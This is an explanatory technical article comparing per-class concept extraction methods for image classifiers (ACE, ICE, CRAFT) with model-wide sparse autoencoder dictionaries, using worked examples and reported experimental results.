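# Explaining image classifier predictions with per-class concept sets or one model-wide concept dictionary

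## What a concept explanation of one prediction consists of

Concept-based explanation methods explain a neural network's output in terms of patterns that people recognise, such as a wheel, fur or a line of lettering. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a score for every label, or class, on a fixed list. The methods discussed here apply to an already trained network and don't change it. Early methods drew a short list of patterns from the images of a single class. Many newer ones use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns one long list of patterns from a whole dataset, and use that list for every class.

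Someone explaining why ResNet50V2, a common classifier, labels a photograph "chain saw" wants to know which patterns in the photograph the network used and where they are. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) extracted six patterns for this class, which they interpreted as the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Their method quantifies each pattern's influence on the class score and maps where the pattern occurs in a particular photograph. The last four patterns are not parts of a chain saw. If they contribute much of the score, the network has partly learned to recognise people working among trees, which a user may want to know before relying on the network.

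### Why heatmaps were not enough

Before concept methods, the usual explanation was a heatmap. An attribution method gives each pixel or small region a number for its effect on the class score and displays the numbers as a coloured overlay on the picture. The overlay covers only the "where" half of the user's question. A bright area around the hands of the person with the saw could mean that the network used the handle, the gloves or the colour of the casing, and the overlay doesn't show which of these it used.

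People tend to read what they already believe into pixel-based explanations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions in identical pixel-based explanations.

The CRAFT paper also compares concept explanations directly with heatmaps. Participants studied images with a model's predictions and an explanation, then guessed the model's predictions on new images. Fel and colleagues divided their accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help. On telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heatmap method 1.34. On fossil leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, worse than no explanation, and no heatmap method scored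 above 1.00. Concepts helped a good deal on only one of the three tasks, so this is thin evidence that they generally help people more than heatmaps do. The six heatmap methods tested also all date from 2017 or earlier.

The first concept method, TCAV (Kim and colleagues, 2018), needed a person to choose each concept in advance and collect example images of it. This limited its explanations to patterns someone had thought of. ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues) and later CRAFT removed this requirement by finding the patterns in the network's computations.

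### Activations, logits and concept vectors

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. An image's activation at a given layer is the vector of numbers that the layer computes for it. Many networks also have a separate activation for each region of the image. A convolutional network has one for each position in a grid, and a vision transformer, the other common design, has one for each small square patch.

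*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits the classifier into two functions at the chosen layer. The lower part, h, maps an image x to its activation a = h(x), a vector of p numbers. The upper part, g, maps a to one logit per class, which is the raw score of that class before the network turns scores into probabilities. If the chosen layer is the last one before the output, the logit of a class is the weighted sum aW + b, where W holds one weight for each entry of a and b is a constant.

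Reading the p entries of an activation one at a time seldom gives a clear explanation, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes a unit in an older convolutional network that responds to curves in two very different orientations. A sparse autoencoder split that unit mainly into three patterns: one for each orientation, and a leftover double-curve pattern that weakened as Gorton pushed the autoencoder towards sparser solutions.

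Concept methods therefore use directions that combine many entries. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable pattern. TCAV trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of a concept's example images from those of random images, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept vector. The automatic methods compute all their concept vectors together, and a person then names each one after looking at the image crops where it is strongest.

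### The shared formula

Run n images, crops or patches through h and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and p columns. The automatic methods then look for two matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ UVᵀ

The matrix V, called the dictionary, has p rows and k columns. Each column is one concept vector, also called an atom. The matrix U has n rows and k columns, and its entry in row i and column j is a coefficient that measures how strongly concept j is present in activation i. The superscript T means that V is transposed, which makes the matrix shapes fit. For a single activation a, the formula is a weighted sum of concept vectors, a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ.

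For example, suppose each activation has three numbers and there are two concepts, "wheel" with vector v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and "lettering" with vector v₂ = (0, 3, 1). A patch with activation (4, 3, 3.2) is then approximately 2v₁ + v₂ = (4, 3, 3), with (0, 0, 0.2) left over. The coefficients 2 and 1 correspond to a strong wheel and some lettering in the patch.

The parts of an explanation of one prediction all refer back to this sum. The coefficients show which concepts are present, and their positions show where. *ConceptScope* (2025), for example, uses a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, to compute a coefficient for every patch of an image. It averages over the patches when a single value is needed for the whole image. An importance score measures how much each concept matters to the class score. This score has to be separate from the coefficient because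 a concept can be strong and still irrelevant. In an example from Fel and colleagues, grass may make up much of the activation for a picture of a St Bernard without being crucial to the label.

The last component is the remainder, a − uVᵀ, which is the part of the activation that the concepts do not reconstruct. It is easy to overlook because importance scores in this framework describe g(uVᵀ), the network's output for the reconstructed activation, rather than g(a), its output for the real one. In tests of ResNet50 on ten classes, the relative reconstruction error was large, between 0.54 and 0.66 depending on the method (0 would be perfect), and a list of concepts alone does not show it.

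### Four ways of solving the same problem

Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that methods which look quite different all minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

| Technique | Requirement | Consequence for one activation | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | Exactly one concept, at fixed strength | ACE |
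| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I, so concept vectors are at right angles | All concepts at once, with positive or negative coefficients | ICE |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | A sum of parts in which nothing cancels | ICE, CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder | U = ψ(A) for a neural network ψ, with at most K non-zero coefficients | A few concepts out of a possibly very long list | SAE methods |

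ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, has two rows because it works with several factorizations.

Each requirement affects what an explanation can express. With k-means, the toy patch above would have to count as either a wheel or lettering, because no row of U can include both concepts. PCA reconstructs activations more accurately than any other linear method with the same number of concepts, but its concept vectors are the directions in which activations vary most. A dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog class varies little, so PCA may give it no concept vector of its own. NMF can only add concepts together, so it tends to produce concepts that behave like parts of a whole.

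On ResNet50, the methods with lower relative error had fewer coefficients at zero. PCA had an error of 0.54 with no coefficients at zero, NMF had an error of 0.57 with 44% at zero, and K-means had an error of 0.66 with 95% at zero. The experiment did not include sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its coefficients in a single pass through a trained network, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for each new image. An SAE also usually adds a learned constant vector to the sum, which the formula A ≈ UVᵀ leaves out. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the rebuilt activation as Dz + b, where D is the dictionary, z the coefficients and b the constant. An explanation that reports only the active concepts therefore omits b, a part of the activation that is the same for every image.

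Techniques that share a formula can still give different answers, because many pairs U and V can fit the same activations about equally well, even within one technique. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) start from this problem in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They treat concepts as hidden causes that generate the activations, and work out which assumptions would make those causes recoverable from the activations alone. They also point out that the same sparse autoencoder can learn very different concepts from the same data if only its random starting values change.

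The formula also assumes that each concept is one direction, which is probably too simple for some concepts. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) let each concept fill a small region of activation space and found that concepts in the vision model DINOv3 typically took two to four dimensions. In their illustration, a standard SAE has one concept vector for a rabbit's face, while their method has a block of directions within which the nose and the eyes occupy different places. In a synthetic test where the underlying patterns were known, their blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each pattern, while a standard SAE recovered about 53% because it scattered a single pattern over several concept vectors. Five related concepts in an explanation may therefore be pieces of a single concept.

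### One image, one class, the whole model

Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one data point and global if it concerns "an entire model, class or sets of examples". The word "global" has since caused confusion because it covers very different cases.

A single-image explanation accounts for one prediction, while a class-level explanation describes how the model recognises a class in general. For example, ACE found that the tyre and the police logo matter for the class "police van", but that the asphalt in almost every picture of one does not. An explanation of the whole model would list the patterns it represents across all classes. A statement that is true of a class can be false for a single image. Fel and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for misclassified images, where the concepts that usually matter for a class may have played no part.

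The concept vectors in a per-class set come only from images that belong to one class, or that the model assigns to it. Those in a model-wide dictionary come from a whole dataset and serve every class. Either vocabulary can be used to explain the prediction for the chain saw photograph, and the explanation still covers only that image even if the dictionary is called "global". A model-wide dictionary is also specific to one model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the usual SAE methods do not find concepts shared between models.

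### Four changes that came together

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) recounts that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular for language models before researchers applied them to vision. The move from ACE and CRAFT to SAEs changed four things: the images that supply the activations, the sign of those activations, the size of the dictionary, and its link to a classification task. These usually change together but can vary separately, so they are not necessarily all due to the autoencoder.

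The choice of images does not depend on the technique. ACE and CRAFT worked class by class in their experiments, but Fel and colleagues wrote in the CRAFT paper that the method can start from any set of images one wants to explain, such as the whole dataset. Conversely, a sparse autoencoder can be used for a single class. In a figure on the class "rabbit", the 2023 paper showed one with an output layer of only ten concepts alongside the older techniques.

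Whether activations can be negative depends mostly on the network under study. Many convolutional classifiers set negative values to zero after each step, which gives NMF the non-negative input it requires. In a transformer, the natural place to read activations is the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs, whose entries can be positive or negative, so plain NMF does not apply. An SAE can handle negative activations because only its coefficients have to be non-negative, while its concept vectors may contain negative entries. Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, two NMF variants, also accept activations of either sign, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared them with SAEs in *Archetypal SAE*. SAEs can also be used on convolutional networks. Gorton trained them on InceptionV1, using activations from all of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

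Gorton's dictionaries were overcomplete, meaning they had more concept vectors than the layer had entries, in this case two to eight times as many. Per-class sets are typically overcomplete too once combined, as Fel and colleagues remark, although overcompleteness is often treated as a special property of SAEs. Ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes already make 10,000 vectors. The difference is that a per-class explanation uses ten of those vectors at a time, and near-duplicates can appear under different classes.

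The link to a task is the least obvious of the four. NMF and a standard SAE are fitted only to reconstruct activations, so neither objective includes the class score. CRAFT links concepts to a class by selecting images by the model's prediction before the factorization and scoring each concept by its effect on that prediction afterwards. The same scoring step can follow an SAE on a classifier, but an encoder such as CLIP has no built-in list of classes.

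Model-wide vocabularies also predate sparse autoencoders. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labelled a network's own units by testing each one against 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, that people had annotated in advance in a set of images. A unit that responded to a pattern outside those annotations got no suitable label, even if the pattern was clear.

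## Building a concept set from the images of one class

To explain why a network labelled a photograph "chain saw", an analyst first needs a list of concept vectors that can be used to express the photograph's activation. ACE, ICE and CRAFT, which appeared between 2019 and 2023, build this list from images of the class. They compute activations for parts of those images and then summarise the activations with a small number of vectors. The methods differ in how they do each step, and some of their choices only work together.

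### ACE: clustering image segments

ACE starts with 50 training images that people have labelled with the class. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to the convolutional classifier Inception-V3, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They found that 50 images were enough, possibly because the relevant patterns appear in most pictures of a class.

ACE uses an algorithm called SLIC to divide each image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It runs SLIC three times per image, to produce 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarsest segmentation can capture a whole object, the middle one a part such as a wheel, and the finest a texture. The three runs give 145 overlapping segments per image and about 7,250 per class. SLIC has no information about objects, so some segments are meaningless or cover several things at once. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted this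 because SLIC is fast and works at any resolution, while the segmentation networks of the time needed more computation and most could not vary the resolution.

The classifier only accepts images of a fixed size, so ACE resizes each segment and fills the area around it with a uniform grey, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. It records the network's activation for each segment at a late layer, "mixed_8". Earlier research had found that people tend to see images as similar when their activations in the late layers of such networks are close together, and ACE relies on this to group segments without human help.

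K-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It also removes clusters that are rare in the class. With 50 images, a cluster has to meet one of these conditions to stay:

- Its segments come from more than half of the images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more than 50 of them.
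- It has more than 100 segments.

These sizes presumably refer to clusters before trimming, since trimmed clusters have at most 40 segments. ACE uses the centre of each remaining cluster as a concept vector and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores, which estimate each concept's influence on the class.

The filtering suits a class-level explanation because it keeps concepts such as asphalt, which appears in almost every picture of a police van, and drops grass that appears in only one. But if an analyst wants to explain the prediction for the picture with the grass, and the grass affected the score, the concept set has no vector for it. Fel and colleagues also criticised how much information ACE discards at this step.

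ACE can also return concepts that look like duplicates to people. In one example, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently. Some other clusters had no clear meaning, but none of them ranked among the five most important concepts for any tested class.

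### ICE: factorizing feature maps

Zhang and colleagues presented ICE as a revision of ACE in *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). A convolutional network already computes a separate activation for each position in a grid, so ICE does not need to cut up the images. It takes the last convolutional layer's grids for images of one class and makes each position a row of the matrix A. With a 7 by 7 grid, for example, 100 images give 4,900 rows. A matrix factorization, usually NMF, then approximates A by UVᵀ.

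Each row of U belongs to one position in one image, so an analyst can put a concept's coefficients back on the grid to see where in the image the concept occurs, though only at the grid's coarse resolution.

According to Fel and colleagues, ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, which uses the same concept vectors at all positions, so two positions with the same activation would get the same coefficients. The criticism could still apply if the network computes different activations for grass at the top and at the bottom.

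A more general drawback of feature maps is that the activation at a grid position in a late layer depends on a large area of the image, so neighbouring objects can affect it. The activation of a separate crop depends only on what is inside the crop.

### CRAFT: predicted labels, crops and mixtures

CRAFT selects images by the network's prediction. For "chain saw", it collects the images that the network classified as chain saws, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues chose this because they wanted to understand the model, not how people had labelled the data. Selecting by label, as ACE does, includes chain saws that the network failed to recognise and excludes other objects that it mistook for chain saws. The analyst may need to explain those mistakes. However, selecting by label keeps the image set the same when comparing two networks. For a class that a network rarely gets wrong, the two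 selections are nearly identical.

CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops of the images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Fel and colleagues avoided ACE's segments because the activation can partly reflect their grey fill. Crops are more similar to the training inputs of current networks, which are usually randomly cropped images. However, a rectangle fits objects less closely than a superpixel does, so a crop around a saw blade will often include some vegetation or part of a tree trunk.

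Such crops would be a problem for k-means, which assigns each crop to a single cluster. A crop that is half blade and half vegetation would pull the centre of its cluster towards a blend of the two, so ACE needs cleaner segments. CRAFT can use untidy crops because NMF can represent each one as a mixture of concepts. Comparing ACE and CRAFT as complete methods therefore cannot show how much of any difference comes from the crops and how much from NMF.

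For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the grid of activations for each crop into one vector, which removes most of the information about where in the crop a pattern appeared. The averaged vectors form the rows of A, which NMF approximates by UVᵀ. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

Finding the best pair of matrices takes too much computation in general (the problem is NP-hard), so CRAFT solves for U with V fixed, then for V with U fixed, and repeats. Each step is a convex problem, which a solver can handle reliably, but the alternation may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. Different starting values can therefore lead to different concepts. Fel and colleagues reported low variance between runs but acknowledged that they had no guarantee of a unique solution. Their evidence comes from curves that track the class score as concepts are added or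 removed. Two different concept sets could produce similar curves, so similar curves do not establish that the runs found the same concepts.

Fel and colleagues used the crops with the highest coefficients to identify a vault, a cross and stained glass as concepts for the class "church", and eyes, a nose and fluffy ears for "English springer", a dog breed. Another way to interpret a concept vector is to generate an artificial image that matches it, using an optimisation procedure. Some concepts remain hard to name, and Fel and colleagues warn that the choice of name can introduce confirmation bias.

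### Placing a new photograph in the set

Once V is fixed, CRAFT can use it to describe any new image. It computes the image's activation a, then solves a non-negative least squares problem to find the non-negative coefficients u that make uVᵀ as close to a as possible.

For example, suppose the set contains only the two vectors from the earlier example, v₁ = (2, 0, 1) for "wheel" and v₂ = (0, 3, 1) for "lettering", and a new image has the activation (4, 0, 1). Ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.82 for the wheel and −0.08 for the lettering, but a negative amount of lettering has no obvious meaning. Non-negative least squares sets the lettering to zero and the wheel to 1.8, with a remainder of (0.4, 0, −0.8).

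CRAFT has averaged over the positions, so the coefficient of 1.8 does not show where the wheel is. To locate it, CRAFT calculates how the coefficient would respond to small changes in the image. In the example, the wheel coefficient equals (2a₁ + a₃)/5 as long as the lettering coefficient stays at zero, which gives its derivative with respect to each entry of the activation. In general, these derivatives come from the conditions that define the least squares solution. Combining them with the network's own derivatives shows how the coefficient depends on each pixel, and standard heatmap methods can then draw a separate map for each concept. ICE gets its maps more directly because it never averages over the grid.

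### Why non-negative factors tend to be parts

A small example shows what the non-negativity requirement does. Suppose that an activation has only two entries, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to lettering, and that there are three crops:

- A crop with only a wheel has the activation (2, 0).
- A crop with only lettering has the activation (0, 2).
- A crop with both has the activation (2, 2).

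PCA finds the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). It represents the wheel as their sum and the lettering as their difference. The reconstruction is perfect, but the concepts are "wheel and lettering together" and "wheel minus lettering", neither of which is a part of a van.

NMF cannot use this solution, because it allows neither the negative entry in (1, −1) nor the subtraction. A vector that combined wheels and lettering would add lettering to the wheel-only crop, and no other concept could cancel it. The only exact solution with two concepts is (1, 0) and (0, 1), apart from scaling and order. NMF gives additive parts in the sense that everything in a concept vector is added to each activation that uses it, so vectors that contain too much produce errors.

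The result depends on the data as well as the constraint. If every crop contained a wheel and lettering in the same proportion, a single vector for both would fit perfectly, and separating them would not improve NMF's fit. Small crops help because they more often show one pattern without the other.

### Why PCA can miss a pattern that is always there

PCA can miss the dog's head in Fel and colleagues' example because it subtracts the average activation before it looks for directions of variation.

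Suppose the first entry of an activation responds to dog heads and the second to grass, and three photographs have the activations (5, 0), (5, 2) and (5, 4). PCA subtracts their average, (5, 2), which leaves (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). Only the grass entry still varies, so PCA returns one useful concept vector, for grass. The head is missing from the list of concepts because it was subtracted with the average, even though the network may depend on the head to recognise a dog.

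NMF does not subtract an average, so it has to reconstruct the head from its concept vectors, but it does not necessarily separate the head from the grass. "Head" and "grass" fit these three activations exactly, and so do "head" and "head with grass". A photograph or crop containing only grass would rule out the second pair.

PCA's weakness comes largely from using the images of a single class. Across all classes, only some images contain heads, so the presence of a head varies. Using crops should also reduce the problem, since many crops of a dog photograph do not include the head.

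### Comparing PCA, k-means and NMF

In the same 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues tested the three techniques on the penultimate layer of three convolutional networks. They used 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes and averaged the results over the classes. ImageNet averages only about 1,200 photographs per class, so the images were probably crops, though Fel and colleagues do not call them that.

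| Measure | Network | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Stability score (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
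| | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The paper defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but its sparsity values only make sense as the share that are zero. K-means uses exactly one concept per activation, so a K-means value of 0.95 implies about 20 concepts per class.

To measure stability, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the most similar vectors across subsets, and compared their directions. PCA was much less stable than the other methods. This is probably because a small change in the data can rotate two of its vectors when activations vary about equally along them. An analyst using PCA might therefore get a noticeably different list of concepts from another sample of the same class.

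NMF came second on every measure for every network in the table. Fel and colleagues preferred it as a compromise, which is reasonable because its reconstruction error was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's and its stability was much closer to that of k-means. K-means would be the better choice if the only goal were to get the same concepts each time.

Two further measures tested whether the reconstructed activations resemble real ones. This matters because the scoring step feeds reconstructions back into the network, which may respond unpredictably to activations it would never produce itself. PCA can reconstruct negative values at a layer where the network only outputs positive ones. On EfficientNetV2, its reconstructions were further from the nearest real activation (2.44) than those of NMF (1.98) and k-means (1.76). On MobileNetV2, the distances for PCA, NMF and k-means were nearly equal,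 at 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15.

None of these five measures tests whether people understand the concepts. On that question, Fel and colleagues cited the human studies in the ICE and CRAFT papers, which they interpreted as support for NMF.

### Choosing the layer and the number of concepts

The choice of layer affects which segments or crops count as similar. Ghorbani and colleagues chose mixed_8 after trying several layers, because earlier layers were better at grouping textures and colours, and later layers were better at grouping objects. ICE and CRAFT also use late layers. When Fel and colleagues repeated their 2023 comparison on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50, the last block generally gave the best results.

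The CRAFT paper itself gives an argument against using the last layer. A classifier has to separate its classes with a linear boundary at the end, so the activations of images from the same class move closer together in the final layers, an effect called neural collapse. Patterns that were distinct earlier, such as a parachute's canopy and its cords, could merge into one concept that people find hard to interpret. Activations that lie close together are also easier to summarise with a few vectors, so the last layer's good results may partly reflect this merging and do not show that its concepts are clearer.

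The number of concepts involves a similar trade-off. Too few concepts force unrelated patterns to share a vector, while too many can split one pattern over several vectors, as may have happened with the three ocean surfaces. For every class, ACE begins with 25 clusters and CRAFT uses 25 concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested tuning ACE's settings for each class in future work, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. A rare class can also have too few images for a useful factorization, which Fel and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation of CRAFT.

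### Splitting an unclear concept at an earlier layer

CRAFT handles merged concepts by applying the method again, hence the "recursive" in its full name. If the analyst cannot make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, where the patterns may still be separate, and runs NMF on those activations. The resulting vectors are sub-concepts. The analyst can repeat this where necessary, so they don't have to choose one layer for the whole class.

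Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts with 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people. In the first task, participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts found the right crop 70.2% of the time when the other four came from an original concept and 74.8% when they came from a sub-concept, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Lay people's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was narrowly significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.043).

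In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent concept, and chose the group that suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and lay people 75.0% (p < 0.001 for both). The task favoured the sub-concept, because a smaller group of more similar images will usually look like a better match for one of its own members, even if the division has no particular meaning. This result is therefore not necessarily stronger than the first task's.

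The intruder task is the better evidence, and it suggests a modest improvement at most. It also does not show what caused the improvement, because recursion both moves to an earlier layer and narrows the set of crops, and participants never saw concepts from the narrower set at the original layer. The improvement might therefore come from the smaller set of crops alone.

### Repeating the procedure for every class

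A concept set for "chain saw" does not help explain a photograph that the network labels "lawn mower", so the analyst has to build a new set for each class. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) applied ACE to ImageNet in *ConceptExplainer* and noted that the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes.

Their system removes concepts whose influence on the class fails a statistical test, then clusters the remaining concepts from different classes. In one example, the clustering linked a "white fur" concept from the class "white wolf" with a similar one from "Samoyed", a white dog breed. Such links can help explain why a network confuses two classes. The clustering happens after extraction, so each concept vector still comes from the images of one class.

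Class-by-class extraction was still in use in 2024. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes CRAFT, presented an interactive demonstration of the most important concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet model.

Sparse autoencoder work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the non-negative coefficients of these procedures, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses variants of NMF for comparison. CRAFT averages activations before it computes coefficients, whereas *ConceptScope* (2025) averages only afterwards and so keeps the location of each concept. *ConceptScope* needs neither superpixels nor random crops, because its image encoder provides an activation for each patch.

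## Building one dictionary for the whole model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the separate factorizations for each class with a single training run on activations from a whole dataset. Every explanation uses the same concept vectors, whether the network labelled the image "chain saw" or "lawn mower".

### Collecting the activations

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues took activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, for a 14 by 14 grid of patches in each of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. One pass over the dataset therefore gave about 250 million activations with 768 entries each, which would take roughly 770 gigabytes to store at four bytes per number. An SAE doesn't need them all at once because it learns from small batches, whereas the usual NMF algorithms work on the whole matrix A.

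Fel and colleagues made 50 passes, processing about 12.5 billion activations in total. Their default dictionary had five concept vectors per activation entry, or 3,840 for DINOv2. They also trained one with 16,000 concepts, including one that responds to barbers but not to their customers. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with only 200 concept vectors on DINOv2 activations from 15,000 photographs of ten ImageNet classes.

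The analyst may also choose which activations to use from each image. For InceptionV1, Gorton sampled ten positions per image and favoured those with large activations, because most positions, such as those on backgrounds, produce small ones. This saves computation, but the SAE is trained on less of the background, which may matter when the background caused a mistake. Gorton also trained some SAEs on only one of a layer's parallel branches, but later found that many patterns spread over several branches.

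*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of sampling activations from language models. Random sampling gave better reconstructions. Picking activations that were far apart, which favoured large ones, gave concepts that were easier to describe in words in 79% of comparisons. The same trade-off may exist for images, but the experiments did not cover vision models.

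### Encoding, selecting and decoding

*TopK* SAEs are a common design. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) gives a compact version, which looks like this for an activation a with p entries and a dictionary V with k concept vectors:

u = TopK((a − b)W)

â = uVᵀ + b

The SAE computes the reconstruction â in four steps:

1. It subtracts b, a learned vector with p entries, called the bias.
2. It multiplies the result by W, the encoder matrix, which gives one number for each of the k concepts.
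3. It keeps the K largest numbers and sets the others to zero. If the numbers are 3.1, 0.4, 2.2, −1.0 and 0.3, and K is 2, only 3.1 and 2.2 remain. These are the coefficients u.
4. It multiplies the concept vectors by their coefficients, adds them up and adds b again.

Training adjusts W, V and b to minimise the squared error ‖a − â‖², averaged over a batch of activations. Many versions also set negative numbers to zero before the selection, so no coefficient can be negative.

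An older design has no fixed K. It sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU) and adds the sum of the coefficients to the loss. This L1 penalty pushes small coefficients towards zero. Gorton's SAEs use this design. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each concept and sets coefficients below that threshold to zero.

TopK gives a patch of clear sky as many concepts as a patch of a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × K largest numbers across n activations. Suppose K is 2 and a batch contains two patches, a street with the numbers 3.0, 2.5 and 1.8 and a sky with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The method keeps the four largest numbers, three from the street and one from the sky.

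During training, a patch's coefficients therefore depend on the other patches in its batch. This would be awkward in an explanation, because the same photograph could get different concepts in different batches. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold, estimated as the average of the smallest positive coefficient kept in each batch. The number of concepts can still vary between patches.

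### Concept vectors that never become active

A concept vector that is never among the K largest gets no training signal, so it may stay unused, or "dead", forever. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes a common remedy. A vector counts as dead if it has been inactive for a set number of activations, typically 10 million. A group of dead vectors, usually 512, then reconstructs the error a − â left by the active vectors. The loss includes the squared error of this second reconstruction with a small weight, typically 1/32, so training pushes the dead vectors towards patterns that the dictionary does not yet cover.

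*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this technique removed almost all dead vectors by the end of training. Another option is to restart them. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies an SAE to a model that designs molecules, restarted at most 2% of the vectors every ten epochs (passes over the data).

Dead vectors do no harm to an individual explanation, since their coefficients are zero. They do make the dictionary smaller than its nominal size.

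### What the loss leaves out

The SAE's loss, like NMF's objective, contains no labels or logits unless the designer adds a class term, as in some later SAEs. Without one, training does not prioritize patterns that affect a prediction.

For example, suppose an activation is (10, 0.5) and a class's logit weights the two entries by 0 and 4. Omitting the second entry adds only 0.25 to the squared error but lowers the logit by 2. An error of 10% in the first entry adds 1 to the squared error but doesn't change the logit. Training to reduce squared error would therefore correct the first entry before the second.

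This can also affect whole activations. Besides an activation for each patch, DINOv2 computes a class token, which summarises the whole image. Many vision transformers base their class scores on this token. In one of the DINOv2 SAEs that Fel and colleagues examined, the class token had the highest reconstruction error of all activations. This is unsurprising because it is only one of about 200 activations per image and so has little weight in the loss. An analyst who wants to explain a class score should check the class token's error separately.

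Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionary contains the directions that a classifier uses in its last layer. For each class, they found the concept vector with the highest cosine similarity to the class's weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For a TopK SAE on a vision transformer, the average was 0.13 with 512 concept vectors and 0.29 with 32,000. On ResNet, the average never exceeded 0.33. A classifier may recognise a van by combining wheels, windows and lettering, none of which matches the direction for "van", so a low score is not necessarily a failure. But the results show that a larger dictionary can't be relied on to include a direction for each class.

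### Signed activations and cancellation

Plain NMF can't reconstruct the negative entries in a residual stream. If a patch has the activation (−1, 2), NMF can reconstruct the 2, but the closest it can get to −1 is 0.

An SAE's concept vectors may have negative entries, so it can get closer, but its concepts can also cancel each other out at least partly.

Suppose the vector for "wheel" is (1, 1) and the vector for "lettering" is (−1, 1). A patch with one unit of each has the activation (0, 2). If a class score depends only on the first entry, the wheel raises it and the lettering lowers it by the same amount. A list of active concepts would include both without showing that their effects on the score cancel.

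Cancellation also complicates removal, because removing a concept can increase part of the activation. If the analyst removes "lettering" from this patch, the activation becomes (1, 1), so its first entry rises from 0 to 1. With plain NMF, removing a concept can only lower entries or leave them unchanged. Concepts can still work against each other in the class score with NMF, because later layers may have negative weights, but they can't do so within the activation itself.

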